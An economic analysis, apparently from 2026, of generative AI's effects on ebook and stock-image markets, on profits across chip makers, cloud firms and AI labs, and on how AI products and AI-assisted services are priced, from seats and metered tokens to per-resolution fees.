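Joel Waldfogel argued that cheaper recording had led to more good music. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) looks for the same effect in books, and counts new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new books as the busiest month of 2022.

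Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of about 48,000 books through software that detects AI text. The share of new books with such text was close to zero in 2022 and passed 60 per cent during 2025. They estimated each book's readership from its number of customer ratings, adjusted for time on sale. Books with AI text received 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. An author's books with AI text also did worse than the same author's other books, but this gap shrank each year.

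The number of good books can rise even as average quality falls. If 10 per cent of 1,000 new books find a fair number of readers, that makes 100 books. If 5 per cent of 3,000 do, it makes 150. Reimers and Waldfogel found a gain of this kind among moderately popular books. So far there is no clear gain among the 200 most popular in each category and month, whereas cheaper recording did lead to better hits in music.

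Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the difference between the most readers would have paid and what they did pay, by about 7 per cent in 2025. That is a small gain, given that the number of new titles tripled. The estimate is also sensitive to method, since the first version of their paper, released in January 2026, suggested an eventual gain of a quarter to a half.

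Authors who had published before AI have released more books since 2023. The latest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that the number of books they release without AI text has been stable. So AI has not driven them out of publishing, though the number of books they publish doesn't show what they earn.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 ebooks, almost all self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime, with daily sales records from a large publisher. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books that sold in a quarter grew 19-fold, while their revenue grew only 9-fold. That comparison overstates the pressure on authors' earnings. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and accumulates older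 titles, which tend to sell less than new ones.

A fairer comparison uses revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it was 35 per cent higher and where AI books appeared latest and were least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from books without AI text, but with only eight genres, a change in readers' tastes could also produce it.

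Books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI made up about a fifth of the sample's sales by mid-2026, up from almost nothing in early 2023. Eight such titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission. Amazon has more than two thirds of the global ebook market and collects that commission whether a person or a model wrote the book. Neither study measured Amazon's profits, so the claim that controlling readers' attention now pays better than it did is only an inference.

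### Stock images

Human creators fared worse in stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and publications license instead of hiring a photographer. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), the economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam study a marketplace that began to accept AI images in December 2022, provided sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, the marketplace still barred AI images from some markets, including images with brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used these markets as a comparison group. Every image had the same price, so AI sellers could not win customers by charging less.

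The newest estimates, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), are that the marketplace's total sales rose by 82 per cent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent and the number of artists actively supplying them fell by 29 per cent. For every 100 images the marketplace would otherwise have sold, it sold 182, with 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. The 2025 version estimated that total sales rose by only 39 per cent, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

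Because sales and the number of artists fell by almost the same proportion, average sales per artist hardly changed. Goldberg suggests that the weaker artists left. If those artists had been selling less than average, the ones who stayed probably sold less than before.

The platform did better. Goldberg and Lam conclude that it benefited from admitting AI images. It pays artists 33 per cent of the net price and keeps the rest, whether or not they use AI. Its revenue may have grown more slowly than sales, because buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images.

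Some kinds of art are harder for AI to replace. Illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style artwork, posted much less after a prominent image generator came out, and viewers bookmarked fewer of their pictures. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a smaller effect on comic artists, who must keep the same style from one picture to the next.

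Thompson predicted in Stratechery that interchangeable creators would have to compete with machines for attention, while distinctive ones would become more valuable. The first half of this forecast fits the stock image market well, but the second half has much less support. The artists who stayed in that market moved into niches and their images improved slightly, but each image was still less likely to sell. In the book market, most genres brought in less per book for authors who avoided AI. These averages could hide gains for famous authors, who are mostly missing from a sample of self-published fiction. Working in a small market doesn't always protect creators either, since Goldberg and Lam found in 2025 that AI took over some of the smallest image markets almost completely.

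### Profits along the supply chain

Chip makers sell to cloud firms, which rent computing power to AI labs. The labs sell access to their models, both to application firms and directly to customers.

The clearest profits are in chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or about $67 of every $100 it took in. Of the rest, about $25 went on producing what it sold and $8 on research and other running costs. A company can keep a margin like that only while its customers lack a good alternative.

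High margins also give rivals and customers a reason to make their own chips, as Google does. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to slip from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This drop is too small to show that competition has begun to reduce Nvidia's margins. But the company's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a fall in demand could be expensive.

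The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in that quarter. They can rent the chips out or use them in their own products. Microsoft favoured its own products when chips were short. Thompson reports in Stratechery that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited higher gross margins and the long-term value of the customers for those products. So even a firm that owns scarce chips expects to earn more by using them in products it sells to its own customers than by renting them out. Cloud firms have also invested in the labs, Amazon in Anthropic and OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so some of the money that labs spend on computing may have come from the cloud firms.

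Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from 147 to 45 per cent. In that quarter, the company spent about 60 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue.

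*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came mainly from an accounting rule. As Anthropic became more valuable, it had to record a higher value for notes that investors could exchange for shares. The company still had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

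A larger risk is that Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing than its present sales could pay for. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion. Even the lower figure is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will have secured scarce computing before its rivals could if growth continues, but if it stops, its computing suppliers will have the stronger claim on its money.

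Application firms, such as those that sell AI tools to lawyers or accountants, pay labs for the models behind their products. Suppose such a firm charges customers $100 a month and pays $40 of it in model fees. If the fees halve, the firm keeps $80 instead of $60, but its rivals' fees have halved too, and one of them will eventually cut its price. The firm can keep the extra $20 only if it has something its rivals lack, such as years of a client's records or a guarantee that the client trusts.

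Customers may be gaining more than any of these firms. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together took in about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. The first figure is an estimate of what people would have been willing to pay, while the second is revenue, and both predate the agents that many companies now pay heavily for. Still, the gap suggests that competition and free services left most of the benefit with users in 2024, as Craigslist's free listings did with people renting out flats.

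### Will models become a commodity?

A commodity is a good that buyers will take from any seller, so competition keeps its price close to its cost. If AI models become commodities, labs will make little profit on each sale.

One reason to expect this is that competition already keeps the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of computing. A memo leaked from Google in May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", argued that open-source developers would overtake the leading labs because adapting an open model was getting cheaper. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, contrasts this argument with the success of ChatGPT, which had 100 million weekly users by the end of that year.

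Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it too, for far less than it would cost to develop the same abilities independently. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals' progress on copying, but Thompson, who has no model to sell, also considers distillation a real problem for the labs.

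The counterargument is that a better model saves its users more than it costs them. In the GDPval calculation, GPT-5 cost 69 cents more per task than GPT-4o but cut the total cost of the task by $95, so a firm could have paid many times GPT-5's price and still saved money. This helps explain why Anthropic can charge ten times as much for Claude Fable as for Haiku 4.5, and why customers on OpenRouter spent much of their savings on better models.

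The evidence supports both arguments, over different periods. Any level of ability soon becomes cheap, but the best available model sells at a high price until a better one comes out. A lab's profit therefore depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion to develop a model that earns $500 million a month more than it costs to run, until rivals catch up. A nine-month lead brings in $4.5 billion, for a profit of $1.5 billion. If distillation shortens the lead to five months, the model brings in $2.5 billion and the lab loses $500 million.

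A lab can protect its lead by restricting access, since competitors can't train on answers they never see. Thompson suggests this was another advantage of limiting Mythos to selected companies. But a restricted model has fewer paying users, so the lab has to charge each of them more.

If models become commodities, the profit will not necessarily disappear. Open-weight models still need chips, and their users would have more money left to spend on computing, for which they would compete with the labs. Thompson argues that Meta should give away its Muse models for this reason. Free models would push down the labs' prices, make it harder for them to afford free consumer services, and leave that market to Meta, which earns its money from advertising.

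### Incumbents and entrants

Azoulay and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was still a leading model, predicted that a few firms would dominate. They rely on David Teece's 1986 theory of who profits from an invention. An inventor who can keep others from copying it can profit from the invention alone, but if copying is easy, the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things needed to turn the invention into a product.

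Azoulay and colleagues expected neither patents nor secrecy to keep new firms out of AI for long, so they looked for scarce complements and named six: computing, the ability to serve models to many users, safety procedures, influence over the tests used to judge models, large amounts of non-public training data, and the information that users generate as they use a model. Success with one can help a firm acquire the others. They therefore expected start-ups to end up building applications on a few firms' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones that Apple and Google control.

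Anthropic's growth is a partial exception. It began in 2021, long after Google and Microsoft had large research teams and data centres, and it now competes with them in models. It needed a lot of money to do so, and according to Mowshowitz it has raised $141 billion, of which it still has $131 billion. It also buys much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which compete with it, so an entrant can evidently reach the top of the model market but has to pay the owners of complementary assets to stay there.

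The prediction for start-ups may have been too optimistic. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to keep adding features that compete directly with software companies, including those that pay to use their models. A start-up has to find customers before its supplier offers something similar, while an established firm already has customers who keep their work in its products.

Azoulay and colleagues saw one likely way to avoid concentration, a "rogue" technology giant that opens its models to weaken its rivals. Their example was Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download. They doubted that Meta would keep its models open for long, because such a company does so only while it helps its other businesses.

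### Whether any AI firm is an aggregator

ChatGPT clearly meets the first of Thompson's three conditions for an aggregator, a direct relationship with users. As long as chips are scarce, it doesn't meet the second, which is that serving another user costs nothing. OpenAI hopes advertising will cover the cost of serving free users, as it did for Google.

The third condition, that new users become cheaper to attract, could hold if each user's conversations improved the model, much as people's searches improved Google's results. Azoulay and colleagues describe this data advantage, but developers who can switch models by changing a line of text have little reason to stay with a popular model once a better one appears. Much of Anthropic's growth also comes from business customers, whom Thompson never meant the theory to cover.

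Labs also lack the power over suppliers that Google has over website owners. Their most important supplies are chips and data centres, and Nvidia's high margins show that buyers have little bargaining power. Thompson nevertheless bets that customers will matter more than chips in the end, because a lab with a popular product will have the money to outbid others for computing capacity. OpenAI argued the opposite in April 2026, telling investors that adding capacity faster than Anthropic gave it a key advantage.

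For now, the firms that behave most like aggregators are those that already did before AI. Meta and Google have billions of users and advertising revenue to pay for serving them. Amazon can deliver another copy of an ebook without using scarce chips, and authors write and upload their books at their own expense. AI has brought Amazon many more suppliers, few of whom have another ebook shop of that size to sell through.

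## How AI-based work is priced and sold

Software companies have long charged businesses by the seat, meaning a monthly fee for each person who uses a program. One more user, like one more reader of a web page, cost almost nothing to serve, so companies had no need to meter what each person did. Seats were also easy to count, and a firm with 500 users could usually pay more than a firm with five.

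Heavy users of language models are expensive to serve. In *Our AI agent experience*, written with Joe Mohen, Cohen (2026) estimates that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month, which leaves a comfortable profit if the seller charges $25 per user per month. But some employees at the consultancy Accenture had been using $500 to $1,000 worth. If 95 of a customer's 100 users are typical and the other five use $500 worth each, the seller takes in $2,500 a month and pays $3,070 for tokens.

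AI can also reduce the number of seats a customer needs. Intercom, which makes software for support desks, grew by only 10 per cent in 2023 as its customers' support teams shrank, according to Sacra's *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams*. AI probably caused little of the slowdown, because Intercom released its AI agent, Fin, only that March. But an agent that answers support questions well would also reduce seat sales, because customers would need fewer support staff.

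Each way of charging leaves different risks with the buyer and the seller:

| What the customer pays for | Who pays if a job needs extra computing | Who pays for a failed attempt | What the buyer has to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seats | Seller | Buyer | How many people use the product |
| Use | Buyer | Buyer | Tokens, and the work they produced |
| Completed results | Seller | Seller | Whether each result is really complete |
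| A share of the value | Seller | Seller | What would have happened without the product |
| Nothing, because advertisers pay | Seller | Seller | For the advertiser, whether the advertisement caused a sale |

Whatever the price covers, the buyer usually suffers the consequences of a wrong answer that nobody notices.

### Charging for use

Metered pricing passes the cost of heavy use to the buyer. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a work on contract theory, points out that it also rewards the seller for wordy answers, while a flat subscription lets the seller save money by providing lower quality.

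GitHub moved Copilot to metered use on 1 June 2026. It had counted requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the extra cost and could no longer sustain this. The basic individual plan still costs $10 a month, but the fee now buys $10 of credit, which customers spend at each model's listed token price. Notebookcheck reported that the change affected 4.7 million paying subscribers. Some reported using up a month's credit in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026). A company can cap its spending, but then work stops when the credit runs out.

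Anthropic has made a similar change for large companies. It used to charge them $200 a month for each Premium user and $40 for each Standard user, with some usage included, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. Now the seat fee includes no usage, and Anthropic bills every token at its standard rates, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter* lists the price of a seat as $20 a month. An employee who uses $5 of tokens in a month therefore costs $25, which is less than the old Standard price, while one who uses $500 of tokens costs $520.

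Labs have been slower to meter individual subscribers. In May 2026 Anthropic announced separate monthly credits for subscribers who run Claude through other programs, but it paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start, according to Digital Applied (2026). Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscriptions bring in 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40 per cent of the computing it uses to answer customers. At those shares, Anthropic earns about a sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from its other customers. Megalaa and colleagues think such subsidies can still make sense to win customers. They report that OpenAI won goodwill by generously resetting its subscribers' usage meters, which forced Anthropic to retreat from several planned cuts to its own subscriptions.

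OpenAI has not moved steadily towards charging by usage either. In April it began selling Codex seats with no fixed fee, charging only for tokens. It closed that option to new seats on its Business plan in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). It does charge some larger companies by the token, at negotiated rates.

The most common arrangement is a subscription with a usage quota. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public prices of AI products in September 2026 and found this arrangement in 16 of 29 products from AI companies that published their prices. The quota limits the seller's loss on each customer and gives the buyer a predictable bill, but the buyer may run out before the month ends. Many sellers express quotas in credits they define themselves, which makes the quotas hard to compare. A seller can change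 how much work a credit buys without changing the advertised price, and can keep the saving if the model behind the product gets cheaper.

Gupta found only one company, DeepSeek, that charged less during off-peak hours. The discount fits Thompson's argument about opportunity cost, since a company that rents out a chip at night, when few customers want it, gives up little other revenue.

### A support desk with 100 seats

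Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 100 seats on its support desk, or $10,000 in all. A seller offers an AI agent for $1 per resolved case instead. The two bills are equal at 10,000 resolved cases a month.

The seller pays for every attempt, including the failures. If the agent resolves half the cases it attempts and an attempt costs 10 cents in model fees, each resolved case costs the seller 20 cents, leaving a margin of 80 per cent on a price of $1. If an attempt costs 40 cents, each resolved case costs 80 cents and the margin is 20 per cent. At that cost, a fall in the success rate from 50 to 40 per cent would eliminate the margin.

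The seller could instead include the agent in the $10,000 seat fee. The table shows how much it would keep each month after paying for the model, ignoring its other costs:

| Resolved cases | Bill at $1 each | Kept from results at 20 cents | Kept from results at 80 cents | Kept from seats at 20 cents | Kept from seats at 80 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
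| 10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | −$6,000 |

A seller that charges a fixed fee per user, or "seat", makes less profit as customers use the agent more, because its costs rise while the fee stays the same. If it charges per result instead, profit grows with each result the agent delivers, as long as the price is higher than the cost of producing it.

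If the agent works well enough for the company to cut the desk to 60 people, a seller that charges for both seats and resolved cases loses $4,000 a month in seat fees. To replace that profit, the seller needs 5,000 resolved cases a month at the lower model cost, or 20,000 at the higher one.

For the buyer, the more important comparison is with wages. If a support worker costs $4,000 a month and resolves 400 cases, each case costs $10 in pay. An AI agent priced at $1 per case can save the company money even when its software bill rises, as long as it needs fewer hours of work from its staff or would otherwise have hired more people.

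### What counts as resolved

Fin is the best-known product priced by outcome. Intercom charges 99 cents for each case Fin resolves, according to Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026), in which co-founder Des Traynor explains why the company was willing to undercut its own software, which is priced per seat. The company has since renamed itself Fin.

By February 2026, Fin was resolving a million customer issues a week and its annual revenue had grown from $1 million to more than $100 million, according to The GTMnow Podcast (2026). At 99 cents each, a million issues a week would bring in only about $51 million a year, so Fin may have other income, or the company may have counted the two figures on different bases. The company also offers a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin misses agreed targets, so it could lose more than its computing costs if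 Fin fails.

The definition of a resolved case matters as much as the price. Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who leaves silently after an answer therefore costs the buyer 99 cents, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

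In the Alibaba experiment, customers returned with the same problem within three days of 38 per cent of chats with human agents. If 38 per cent of the cases a buyer paid for were unresolved, and those customers sought help through another channel, each actual resolution would cost about $1.60. A buyer therefore needs to track its customers across email, telephone and chat to know how many of the cases it pays for were resolved.

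In March 2026 the company began charging for "outcomes" rather than only "resolutions" (Fin, 2026). Buyers now also pay 99 cents when Fin completes a set procedure that ends by passing the case to a person, so they pay for both the agent and the employee. They still pay nothing when Fin passes on a case because the customer asked for a person. Sales teams pay $9.99 for each suitable prospect Fin identifies, whether or not the prospect buys anything.

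Salesforce and Zendesk, two of Intercom's larger competitors, have also charged per conversation or per resolved case. Gupta found no product outside customer service priced this way, and suggests that firms can base a contract on an outcome only if it is observable and easy to attribute. That rules out much of the advice and strategy work that is expensive to check. Even where a contract is possible, *Teaming Up with AI* warns that AI often judges the results, and that such judgments are generally noisy and costly. If a few firms dominate the market, only large buyers may have the power to demand outcome-based contracts.

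### A share of the value, or advertising

A seller could go further and charge a share of what the customer gains. Suppose it charges 10 per cent of the savings its AI agent negotiates with a firm's suppliers. If the firm's costs fall by $50,000, the fee is $5,000. But if lower market prices would have cut those costs by $30,000 anyway, the agent saved only $20,000 and the fee should be $2,000. The seller must cover its own costs even if it earns nothing, so it will want a large share, while the buyer has an incentive to credit its own staff for the gain. None of the seven pricing methods that Gupta identified works this way.

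Advertising lets firms offer AI free to users, but it pays for only a small amount of computing. Suppose advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, or one cent per view, and computing costs $2 per million tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens costs a fifth of a cent, so one ad view pays for five answers. An agent's job that processes 420,000 tokens, like the earlier 20-step example, costs 84 cents without caching and would need 84 ad views.

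The advertiser has to work out which sales would have happened anyway, much as a buyer who pays a share of savings has to work out which savings would have. Users can't easily tell whether an assistant recommended a product because it was the best one or because its maker paid.

### The repricing of software companies

In 2026 investors worried that AI agents would reduce demand for conventional software, and by April some had declared the industry dead. A fund of software shares then rose 41 per cent by mid-October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). A rise of that size offsets an earlier fall of 29 per cent. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had argued in August that the sell-off was a misguided panic that also hurt strong companies. Software shares reached their highest level of the year in October.

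The recovery did not last for every company. *Salesforce Aktie* (AktienCheck, 2026) reports that Salesforce lost 16 per cent of its value in a week in November, and that ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, had fallen almost 43 per cent since January. The drop is poor evidence about the future of per-seat pricing, because AI shares in general were falling at the time. *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (MarketWatch, 2026) describes investors as shaken by trouble at Nvidia.

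Salesforce then reported a strong quarter on 2 December, but its shares fell again because its forecast was weak, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Share prices depend on the profits investors expect in the years ahead, so a good quarter does not prove the pessimists wrong.

Software companies have mostly kept charging per user, or "seat", and added charges based on usage. Salesforce sells its AI agents by credits, conversations, users and resolved cases, while monday.com, which makes project management software, now sells seats with AI credits, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, set 3 December as the start date for billing most of its new usage charges. One of these covers some of the customer requests that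 an AI agent resolves without a person, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*.

Buyers have some bargaining power over these new charges. Microsoft, Workday and others have offered discounts on AI products to customers tired of price changes, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*.

### Law firms, consultancies and outsourcing

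Lawyers who bill by the hour have much the same problem as companies that charge per seat. If a firm charges $400 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to six hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400. The firm can sell the four spare hours if other clients are waiting. Otherwise it loses $1,600 in revenue, which gives it a reason to avoid the tool. Under hourly billing, the client also pays for any overrun and can seldom tell whether each hour was necessary.

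With a fixed fee, the firm pays for any overruns and keeps any savings, at least until a competitor offers a lower price. Professional rules may limit how much of the savings the firm can keep. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. It added that an unchanged fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much quicker.

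According to Cohen, more than 65 per cent of Accenture's new contracts by value have fixed prices, so Accenture pays for tokens out of its own margin on that work and keeps any savings in staff time. Suppose a consultancy charges $100,000 for a project that takes 800 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, leaving a margin of $20,000. Spending $3,000 on tokens raises the margin to $33,000 if it cuts the hours by a fifth, but lowers it to $17,000 if it saves no time. In October Accenture began paying centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month and charging anything above that to projects, which gives project managers a reason to ask what the extra use achieved. Accenture disputes reports that it has put a firm limit on its employees' access.

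Clients can also stop buying and do the work themselves. An agency quoted $60,000 to build a website for a company Cohen and Mohen had invested in. Three employees who had never built a website made it instead, in three days and with a few hundred dollars of tokens. Their nine days of staff time would add several thousand dollars to the cost, and Cohen and Mohen, who tell the story, are arguing for more spending on AI. But the agency still lost the whole job, and changing its hourly rate would not have prevented that.

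Outsourcing firms that bill by headcount face a similar risk. Suppose one supplies 100 support workers at $3,000 a month each, or $300,000 a month. If AI allows 70 people to do the same work and the client pays only for them, revenue falls to $210,000. If the firm instead charges $5 for each of 60,000 cases, revenue stays at $300,000 and the firm keeps the savings, but it has to pay for failed attempts and any rise in computing costs. At the next renewal, the client will probably point to AI agents priced at about $1 a case. Employment of the youngest American customer service representatives has already fallen, though that alone doesn't show what outsourcing firms earn.

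### A legal letter for £2

Garfield AI, a law firm in England, shows how a fixed price can work when the task is narrow. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and charges about £2 for a letter reminding a customer to pay. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, approved it in 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services through AI. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work. The client must approve each step, and the system does not propose case law, which a language model might invent.

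At £2 a letter, checking every letter would be hard to afford. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, a two-minute check uses up the whole price. Checking one letter in 20 costs an average of 10p a letter. The founders planned to check everything at first and then move to samples, which is reasonable only if serious mistakes are rare and the letters are similar enough for a sample to reveal the mistakes.

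The low price could also create new demand. A plumber owed £200 might never pay a solicitor to chase the debt but could easily risk £2 on a letter. The client can see whether the letter went out and whether the money arrived, but Garfield charges for the letter even if the debtor ignores it. The company can charge more for later steps, so the £2 letter may partly be a way to win clients.

### Which businesses are likely to gain

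AI is most likely to help a business that can charge well above its costs, including the cost of failed attempts, for work that customers can easily check. It helps more if many people currently go without the service, such as help with small debts. A business is in a weaker position if its income depends on how many people or hours its customers need, or if it has promised heavy users unlimited work for a flat fee. Private records, legal responsibility or a trusted name may partly make up for this.

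Public prices can't show how many firms fit either description. In Gupta's sample, 23 of the 52 products from AI companies had no published price, and large customers often negotiate discounts on the rest. Intercom's figures come from its own executives and exclude the cost of Fin's failed attempts. A better study would track the same customers before and after they switch from paying per seat to paying per result, including their total spending, their staffing and how many people came back with the same problem. For law firms and outsourcing companies, researchers would also need the prices in renewed contracts, because AI can make a firm look more profitable under an old fixed-price contract until its client negotiates the next one.
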